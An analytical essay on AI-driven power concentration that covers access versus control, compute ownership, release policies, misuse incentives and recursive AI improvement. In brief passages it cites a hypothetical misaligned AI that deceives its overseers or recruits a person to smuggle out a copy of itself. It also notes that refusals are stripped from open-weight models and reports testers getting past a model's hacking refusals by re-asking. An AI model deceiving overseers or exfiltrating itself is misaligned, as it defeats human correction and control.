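# Concentration of power and incentives for misuse when powerful AI is widely available

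## The argument and the terms it uses

Concentration of power is a state in which a few people can decide matters that affect many, and the many cannot stop or replace them. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI could create such a state or make an existing one much more extreme. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's essay for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme case, in which a handful of people decide everything important about the future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, fears both that a dictator or rogue company could use AI to dominate everyone else and that a terrorist or lone attacker could rent the same technology to kill people.

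The argument opposes a hopeful view that differences in ability between people should shrink if everyone can use powerful AI, and that few people should have much to gain by force if AI also makes goods plentiful. Hadshar accepts part of this view, granting that competition between AI companies could keep putting smarter models into consumers' hands and push society towards greater equality. The argument has five premises and depends on a distinction between access and control.

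Access means being able to use an AI system on terms that someone else sets and can change. Control means being able to decide how to train the system, what it will do, who may use it and how many copies run. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI offers the model only to security customers it has approved. Those customers have access, but OpenAI has control because it decides whom to approve. Control also depends on computing power, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI.

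AI systems of late 2026 can do long stretches of skilled work, though unevenly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by how long the tasks they complete would take a person. Its November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), extends that work. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's own AI agents had a success rate of 46% on research tasks of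 two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on the actual work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### The five premises

1. Wide access to AI is not wide control of it. This would be false if ordinary users could run models as good as the best, in comparable numbers, on terms that no company or government could change.
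2. Control of AI can grow into a lasting advantage. This would be false if rivals always caught up, or if courts, regulators and voters could always take the advantage away again once it had formed.
3. AI labour reduces the need for human cooperation, which has limited power until now. This would be false if rulers and companies went on needing just as many people who could refuse, or if AI systems refused abusive orders as often as people do.
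4. Some actors therefore gain from misuse of AI, both among those who control it and among those who only have access. This would be false if restraint were worth more than the gamble to everyone who had the means.
5. Abundance does not remove this gain. This would be false if people wanted power only for the sake of goods that plenty would give them anyway, or if a comfortable life always made the gamble too risky.

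The conclusion is that people would still have reasons to concentrate power or misuse AI even if AI were widely available and goods were plentiful.

Refuting one premise would not always refute the rest. If rivals caught up and no lead in AI lasted, would-be dictators would have less to hope for, but a person who rents a model to help build a weapon does not need a lasting lead, or even a company. The case about users with access rests mostly on AI making harmful projects cheaper and easier. The case about those in control has more requirements: a lead must form, it must last long enough to matter, and the people who could have obstructed its use must have lost some of their ability to do so.

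The premise about lasting advantage is probably the most speculative of the five. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one mechanism. If growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger over time even when leader and follower move along the same curve. Whether AI will produce such growth is an open question. Hadshar lists reasons why it might not, including that the feedback from AI systems improving AI systems could be weak and let laggards catch up. The premise is only that an advantage can last, so it can hold even if there is considerable doubt about how likely that is. The argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that some people will keep a reason to act, which does not imply that anyone will act or succeed.

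It also does not follow that the result would be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, for concentrated power in general, a case for permanent disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It does not treat either concentrated access or wide diffusion as automatically safe.

### Power, wealth and abundance

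In this argument, power is the ability to make decisions that affect other people and to carry them out over those people's objections. It comes in degrees. A general who seizes one government has concentrated power in that country. But Hadshar notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, and that someone who captures one may still be far from ruling everything.

Income inequality is different from concentration of power, and either can exist without the other. In a country where a few families own most of the wealth, incomes are very unequal, but other people can still restrain those families if courts rule against them, voters raise their taxes and newspapers report what they do. Hadshar raises, as a reason for hope, the possibility that AI creates so much wealth that most people live far better than the richest do today, while a small group holds all political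 power. Hadshar adds that this would depend on the powerful choosing to allow it. Nobody in that world would be poor, but people outside the group could do nothing if its members changed their minds.

Wealth can still lead to power. Governments currently have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax. Hadshar argues that if AI companies supplied the vast majority of public revenue, that reason would disappear, and governments might attend mainly to the companies. This is a claim about what extreme inequality could cause. Income figures cannot show whether it has happened in a given country, because that depends on who can still overrule whom.

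Abundance means a state in which producers can make the material goods people want at very low cost relative to incomes. If AI made everything cheap but also destroyed wages, and nobody redistributed the gains, people with no income could not afford the goods, so this would not count as abundance. The definition therefore assumes the case most favorable to the hopeful reply, in which people can afford what is produced, and the fifth premise has to hold even in that case. Cheap production does not increase the supply of land with a view, high office, or other goods whose value depends on having more than others do.

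### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to harm others or to gain power over them without legitimate authority. Accidents are not misuse because they are not deliberate. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. They call this a mistake. Misuse is also committed by people, which distinguishes it from misalignment, their term for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving its overseers a persuasive answer that it knows to be wrong. Real cases can combine these categories. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a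 copy of itself.

Their definition of misuse is too narrow for this argument. It covers a user who acts against the developer's intent, so it would exclude a company that turned its own model against a government. Other writers use broader categories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a category of malicious use, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* paraphrases as covering anyone who intentionally uses AI to cause harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explicitly counts designers as well as users among the people who might misuse AI.

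Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that obedient AI does not solve the problem, because large-scale misuse requires AI that does at least roughly what its operator wants. An operator who cannot get a system to follow a long plan, for example, cannot use it to run a dictatorship. Many techniques that make AI more obedient may therefore reduce the danger from misalignment but increase the danger from misuse. They do not think this trade-off is true by definition, since a system that served the goals of every being whose interests count morally would have nobody left outside to harm. But any smaller group has a strong incentive to make the system serve that group alone. Hadshar points out that distrust of AI can also deter misuse, because people who suspect a system might turn on them will be less willing to try to seize power with it.

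"Without legitimate authority" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Police who use AI to search a suspect's messages under a court warrant are exercising power over that person, but most people would not call it misuse. Using the same software against opposition candidates would be misuse. Legality cannot be the only test, because a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost anything legal. It also matters whether the people affected can still contest the decision and remove whoever made it.

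### When misuse pays

Suppose that an official controls a country's automated security forces, has lost an election, and considers staying in office by force. For an actor in this position, misuse pays when

pG + (1 − p)F − c > B

Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of success, and F is the value of what the actor has left after failure, which is negative if failure means prison. The cost of the attempt, including the helpers it needs, is c. B is the value of restraint, which in this case means going home peacefully. The incentive to misuse is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. All values are values to the actor, so harm to other people counts only as far as the actor cares about it.

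Let p = 0.2, G = 100, F = −20 and B = 0, in arbitrary units. Success contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20 and failure contributes 0.8 × (−20) = −16, which leaves 4 before subtracting c. If c is 10, the result is −6, and the official does better to leave. If AI cuts c to 2, the result is +2, and the official does better to make the attempt, even though it still has an 80% chance of failing.

Solving for p gives the chance of success above which misuse pays:

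p > (B + c − F) / (G − F)

With c at 10 the official needs a chance better than 25%. With c at 2, a little over 18% is enough.

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect c to fall. Anyone who recruits helpers has to persuade them as well as pay them, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Hadshar argues that the leaders of undertakings that large had to convince their workers that the work was at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove much of that need. Amodei similarly observes that autocrats have needed people to carry out repression, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. A refusal can also make the attempt fail, so replacing people with machines may raise p as well as lower c.

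Abundance affects the argument mainly by raising B. If it made a quiet retirement worth 3 instead of 0, the official with costs of 2 would again do better to leave. Abundance might also raise G, since a richer country is worth more to control, although an extra fortune adds little for someone whose wants are nearly satisfied. Much of the dispute over the fifth premise is about whether B or G rises faster.

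People do not decide by this formula alone, but some of their other motives, such as fear, can be made to fit it. Hadshar warns that if everyone believes that everyone else is trying to seize power, some will try to seize it first to stop the others. The formula can represent this fear as a low B, because restraint is worth little to someone who expects a rival to strike. Loyalty and conscience are harder to fit. A bad conscience could be entered as a cost, but anyone who adds such entries freely can make the formula fit whatever a person did, and then cannot use it to predict anything.

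Actors also misjudge p. An official who faces the old costs of 10 and believes p is 0.3 when it is really 0.2 will calculate a value of +6 and go ahead with an attempt whose real value is −6. Plotters surrounded by flatterers may well make errors of this size.

The formula is weakest for lone attackers. Amodei describes most of them as disturbed people, whose behaviour is unpredictable and irrational almost by definition. He thinks the best objection to his own fears is that such people may not use the means AI offers, since a biological attack could take months of patient work and might infect the attacker. He still considers this flimsy protection because, even if the motive is very rare, only one person among millions needs to have both the motive and the means over several years.

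## Who can use AI and who controls it

Whether wide access to AI also means wide control depends on the level of access people have. There are six levels, from typing questions into a chatbot to working with a model that its developer has not released.

| Level | What the holder can do | Who can take it away | Roughly how many hold it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model through a company's service | Give it questions and tasks, within the company's rules | The company | About a billion people on ChatGPT alone |
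| Running an open-weight model | Run private copies that the developer cannot monitor or change | Nobody can recall the model, but a cloud company can withdraw rented chips | Unknown; anyone with suitable hardware can do it |
| Altering an open-weight model | Retrain it for a new task or remove its refusals | As for running one | Unknown, but probably far fewer, since it also takes skill |
| Owning large amounts of computing power | Decide whose models run on it and how many copies | Governments; chip makers can also refuse to supply more | Five companies own about 71% of the world's total |
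| Training a frontier model | Decide what the model can do, what it will refuse and who gets it | Governments, investors and the owners of any rented chips | About five American companies, with several Chinese ones some months behind |
| Using an unreleased model | Work with abilities that the public does not have yet | The developer | Developers' own staff and, for some models, partners they choose |

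The levels do not build on each other in strict order. A developer may invite a bank to try an unreleased model, but the bank cannot train anything like it. A company can also own many chips without having a leading model. Oracle, for example, mainly rents out its AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

### Using a company's service

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has by far the largest audience. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, so about one user in eighteen paid. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users by mid-year.

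All of these people have access on terms that a company can change. Google, for example, put its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on general sale in October and charges for it by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* gives the opening price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written, with both prices doubling after 30 November. A firm that built a product on Argon in October must then pay twice as much or rebuild the product around another model. Competition limits how far Google can raise prices, because customers can leave, but those who move to another company's service have to accept that company's terms.

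### Running and altering open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model escape most of these terms. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, described the difference in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers did not need to undo its training and just asked again a few times.

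The hardware needed to run open-weight models varies widely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The best open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip with 80 gigabytes. A university or a medium-sized firm could afford that much hardware, but few households own it.

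How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on the skill. For general ability, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from the lag of about three months that Epoch measured in October 2025. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

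AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. In its internal tests of models from most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

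That narrowing may not last. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index.

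All of these estimates count from a closed model's release date, so they leave out any time the developer's staff had the model before then. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and open-weight models match it four months after release, people who rely on open weights are seven months behind that company's staff.

### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts them into the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. The data miss some owners, and peak speed is a rough guide to how useful a chip is in practice, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general picture.

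Ownership is also different from use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware on which their models run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers used at the end of 2025, whoever owned the chips:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
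| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an estimation error. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million were in operation worldwide at the time, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five developers would then have used between 38% and 51% of the total, and Epoch judges that they used less than half. Much of the rest goes to systems that choose what people see on social media, to smaller AI companies, and to customers who run open-weight models.

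OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power may well grow. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, while spending by the whole industry was heading for an annual rate of nearly $1 trillion. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch, the two companies start with 20% of the world's total, and their computing power grows a third faster than that total. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Epoch does not present this as a forecast, and the two companies would have to keep funding that growth.

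Because so many developers rent chips, several companies often share control of a single model. Anthropic decides how to train Claude and what Claude should refuse, but Amazon and Google own most of the chips Anthropic uses. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). All three suppliers develop their own AI models. Contracts presumably stop them from switching Claude off at will, but they can decide how much capacity to offer when a contract ends. Google and SpaceXAI come closer to full control of their own models because they own most of the chips those models run on.

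The distribution between countries is even more uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for the rest of the world. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

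A government can tax the chips in its country, restrict their export or order their owners to cut off a customer, even though it doesn't own them. People in a country with few chips depend on decisions by foreign companies and governments. China is unusual in having a small share of the chips but supplying many of the best open-weight models, including those from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

### How companies released the strongest models of 2026

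The companies that trained the strongest models of 2026 did not immediately offer them to everyone. Anthropic set the tightest limits in April, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In AISI's tests, this model and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. Anthropic gave access to its own staff, a small number of customers and the members of Project Glasswing. It chose the project's members, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Other banks and software companies needed an invitation to use the model.

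OpenAI restricted particular functions instead. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September and said in its announcement that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. It reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. Subscribers and approved testers therefore both use OpenAI's latest technology, but only the testers can use it to break into a test network.

Some of Google's restrictions on Argon were temporary. When Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, Google released it first to the governments and trusted partners in its Fairwind Program. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that it was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that people on Google's free plan still could not use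 it. The cheapest subscription that includes it costs $20 a month in the United States.

With the wider release, most people willing to pay could use the ordinary model two weeks after the announcement, but Google still chose who received the more dangerous version. According to The News' *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*, the Fairwind programme gives a version of Argon with special cyber abilities to security specialists Google has vetted, and Google planned to admit hundreds of new partners to the programme.

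A developer's own staff may also benefit from a model before anyone else does. Google reports that Argon helped its engineers submit over 35% more code written with AI agents, and that they had to undo almost a third fewer changes. These are the company's own figures, and more code is not necessarily better software. But if the gain is real, a company gets some advantage from any weeks in which it has such a model to itself.

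A company could also decide never to sell its best model. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) considers a developer that keeps its most advanced AI for itself and refuses to sell it even to its own government. Cotra proposes a law that would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, with a third party checking compliance. A list of products on sale could not show whether a company was keeping back a much better model.

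### Ten copies and a million

Suppose two organisations have the same model, but one can run ten copies and the other a million. Each copy works about as fast as one person. How much the difference matters depends on the task.

The number of copies of a model that an organisation can run matters most for work that the copies can share. Suppose two organisations have a model that can read people's messages and pick out critics of the government, but one can run a million copies and the other only ten. If a copy needs six minutes per person, checking the recent messages of ten million people takes a million hours of work. The larger organisation finishes in one hour, while the smaller one needs 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, which is too slow to monitor a whole country.

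It matters much less when each step has to wait for the one before. Let a project contain S hours of work that must happen in sequence and P hours that copies can divide among themselves. With n copies it takes

T = S + P / n

Suppose a project involves 100 hours of work that can't be split among copies of an AI model and 900 hours that can. An organisation with ten copies needs 100 + 90 = 190 hours, while one with a million copies needs just over 100. The larger organisation has 100,000 times as many copies but still takes more than half as long. Experiments that take weeks, building work and official permits all add to the time that can't be split, because extra copies don't speed them up.

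Searching for something rare is a different case. If each copy makes one independent attempt and succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one attempt in 100,000 would find a flaw in a program, ten copies of a model making one attempt each have a 0.01% chance of finding it, and a million copies have a chance above 99.99%. If each attempt has a one in two chance of success, ten copies already succeed 99.9% of the time, and more copies add almost nothing. If the model cannot do the task at all, more copies do not help. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of an organisation that can run more copies, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a software flaw, because it either works or does not, and hard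 for a political strategy.

In a direct contest, each side's result depends on what the other side has. For example, two campaigns might use copies of an AI to talk with voters, one with 100,000 times as many copies as the other. If each campaign's share of the conversations equals its share of the copies, the smaller campaign gets one conversation in every 100,001. It would get half of them if both campaigns had the same number of copies.

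For many everyday purposes, it hardly matters whether someone can run one copy of an AI system or many. One good copy is enough for a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis, or for a person who wants advice on committing a single crime. Control of many chips therefore matters less for some kinds of misuse than for others.

The two organisations would also pay very different amounts. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre. That is at most $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. If each copy needed one H100-equivalent, ten copies would cost up to $500,000 a year and a million copies up to $50 billion, which is the amount OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in the whole of 2026. On Epoch's median estimates, only three of the five developers had enough chips at the end of 2025 to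 run a million copies, and they would have had to stop all their other work to do it. The number of copies per chip varies with the model and the task, so these sums only show the scale. Running more copies per chip would lower the cost for both organisations, but one would still have 100,000 times as many copies as the other.

### Open weights, low prices and control

Open-weight models and price competition could make the difference between access and control much less important. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has much of the control as well as access, because it can decide what the model will do and who may use it, and no company can withdraw it. These models are also good enough for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made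 Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Among closed models, Engadget reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on one combined index of tests at 60% of the cost per task, at least at its introductory prices. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. If customers can easily switch between them, each company has limited power over its customers.

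Training a competitive model may not require the largest stock of chips. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in January 2026. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Moonshot AI appears to have trained its model with about one eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. If the gap is roughly this large, though, a developer with far fewer chips can follow closely.

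A person who has a model's weights can run only as many copies as their chips allow. Chips became scarcer in 2026 despite rapid growth in supply. Epoch reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis by Emberson and Sevilla in which demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. More supply would lower prices, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. But if everyone's stock of chips doubles, an organisation that could run ten copies can run twenty, while a rival that could run one million can run two million. The smaller organisation can do more work, but it is no better placed to compete with its rival.

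People who hold open weights also depend on developers for major improvements. They can retrain a model for a particular task, but to get the next big improvement they need a developer that can afford to train a new model and chooses to publish it. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published the weights of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025, but offered the much larger Qwen3-Max that September only through its own service. Anyone who had built on the open model could keep it, but had to accept Alibaba's terms to use the better one.

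Defence depends on how many copies of a model the defender can run and how new the model is. A hospital trying to find the flaws in its software before a criminal does can lose if the criminal has a newer model or can afford many more attempts. If the hospital rents extra chips to keep up, it will quite possibly rent them from one of the five companies that own most of the supply. The hospital then controls its model but only has access to the hardware, and the owner of the chips can raise the price when the contract ends.

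Open-weight models weaken, but do not refute, the premise that wide access to AI is different from wide control over it. They are within several months of the best released models, and people who run them on their own hardware are largely free of a provider's terms. But a small group of companies can run far more copies than anyone else. Open weights therefore spread control most to people whose aims need only a few copies, and least for work such as mass surveillance, where a million copies give much more power than ten.

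## How control of AI can grow into a lasting advantage

Running far more copies of a model than anyone else matters much more if rivals cannot catch up. A leading company could keep them behind by spending its revenue on more computing power, using its AI to speed up its own research, collecting income that used to go to workers, and keeping its best model to itself. So far, the leading AI companies have often overtaken one another, which is evidence against a lasting lead, though weaker than it first appears.

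### Revenue that buys computing power

A company that sells a good model can spend the revenue on computing power, use it to train a better model, and sell that one for more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of several feedback loops in AI progress and consider it obvious that the loop already operates inside individual companies.

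In a loop of this kind, scale alone widens the leader's advantage only if revenue rises by a larger percentage than computing power. Suppose that two companies spend all their revenue on new computing power each year, and that the leader starts with twice as much as its rival. If 1% more computing power brings in 0.5% more revenue, the leader's advantage shrinks from 2 times to 1.4 times after one year and 1.2 times after two. If 1% more computing power brings in 1.2% more revenue, the advantage grows from 2 times to 2.3, 2.7 and then 3.3 times over three years.

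A slight edge in quality might grow into a lasting advantage if nearly all customers insisted on the best model, because the company with that edge would then win most of the market. It would not if many customers were content with a slightly worse, cheaper one. We can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues list how capability responds to computing power, and how output responds to capability, among the quantities that economists still have to estimate.

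Followers also benefit from cheaper training. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. The estimates range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 each year, depending on the study, the scale of the training and how much of the training process is covered. At a factor of 3, a model that costs $900 million in computing power to train would cost $300 million a year later and $100 million the year after that. The leader can use the more efficient methods too, and cheaper training by itself only helps a follower reach last year's frontier.

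Epoch AI found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index for about a year. Every later leader has lost first place much sooner. OpenAI's o1 lasted the longest of these, at slightly more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by about the beginning of July 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

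These figures count models, not companies, so the count goes up when OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a newer one, even though OpenAI has kept the lead. On the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI had the best publicly released model from August 2025, when it released GPT-5, until June 2026, except for about three weeks in November and December when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. That run is much longer than seven weeks, but some of the margins were tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and the uncertainty on each score spans more than ten points.

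The same table shows how quickly a rival can close a gap. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, it was five points ahead of the best model from any other company. The frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. Anthropic closed almost all of the gap with Fable 5 in less than seven weeks.

The lead has been far more stable across countries. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A small group of American companies has thus kept the lead for years, even as they overtook each other.

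Close competition also affects which firms profit. According to *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, if the top model's lead over its competitors has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all, and profits should go to firms that fit models to their customers' own data. That would weaken the loop from revenue to computing power for every developer.

Hadshar describes how the loop could make a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI richer than the rest of the world combined if nobody kept up. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. One that started at 1% and doubled its income every year, while everyone else's grew by 3%, would pass half of the total in about seven years and 99% in about fourteen. By then the world economy would be more than 160 times its present size, so the scenario assumes a great deal of growth. Hadshar thinks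 many complications make this outcome less likely, but still considers it possible.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already help with the research that produces their successors. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work. It also says that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that a system that can is not inevitable.

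Cotra argues that this kind of feedback could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with such a lead around the time AI matches people at AI research would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

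The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, doubles every d months. A company that is t months ahead then leads by a factor of

2^(t / d)

For a lead of three months, counting a month as four weeks, this gives:

| Doubling time | Size of a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| Four months | 1.7 times |
| Two months | 2.8 times |
| One month | 8 times |
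| Two weeks | 64 times |

A doubling time of four months is close to recent measurements, while two weeks is hypothetical. Being able to finish tasks 64 times as long also doesn't make a model 64 times as powerful in any useful sense, since the extra ability might help a great deal in designing weapons and very little in winning a lawsuit.

The gap may not last either. Suppose the leader's doubling time drops to two weeks for three months and then returns to four months, and its rival has the same burst three months later. The leader is 1.7 times ahead at the start, 64 times ahead when its burst ends, and 1.7 times ahead again three months after that. The burst therefore gives the leader a short period of overwhelming superiority, and any permanent advantage has to come from what the leader does during that period. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive use of such AI could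 rapidly develop weapons that would threaten even the American military.

The feedback could become strong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. While AI's contribution is small, its growth adds little to total research. But if AI did the equivalent of 1% of human research and that amount grew tenfold every year, it would equal all human research after two years and be ten times as large after three.

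More research effort does not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the feedback would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired no more researchers and bought no more chips for training. In their basic model this happens when

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms directly changes the amount of further improvement made in a year. It is low when past discoveries have used up the easy ideas. A 1% improvement in algorithms also raises AI capability by c%, and each 1% increase in capability raises yearly improvement by b%. The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate can rise only if yearly improvement grows faster than the stock of past improvements.

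With the invented values a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.8. AI is helping its own development, but progress still slows down unless people add researchers or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, so that b is 1, the total rises to 1.2 and progress speeds up even without more researchers or chips. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that a alone is well below 1, which is why those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

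Cunningham and colleagues also use real data to make a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is. They calculate that it would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the real figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. If the index rises by 14 points in a year, gains of 9% a point compound to make research about 3.3 times as productive, compared with about 7 times for gains of 15%. On these numbers, the feedback is already considerable but too weak to sustain itself.

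The estimate depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising. In a 2026 research note for METR, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and called the calibration a very loose first draft. Some newer data point the same way. Epoch AI looked at contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found that the share of working days on which they merged code representing a very large amount of effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This shows that programmers are producing more, but programming is only one part of research.

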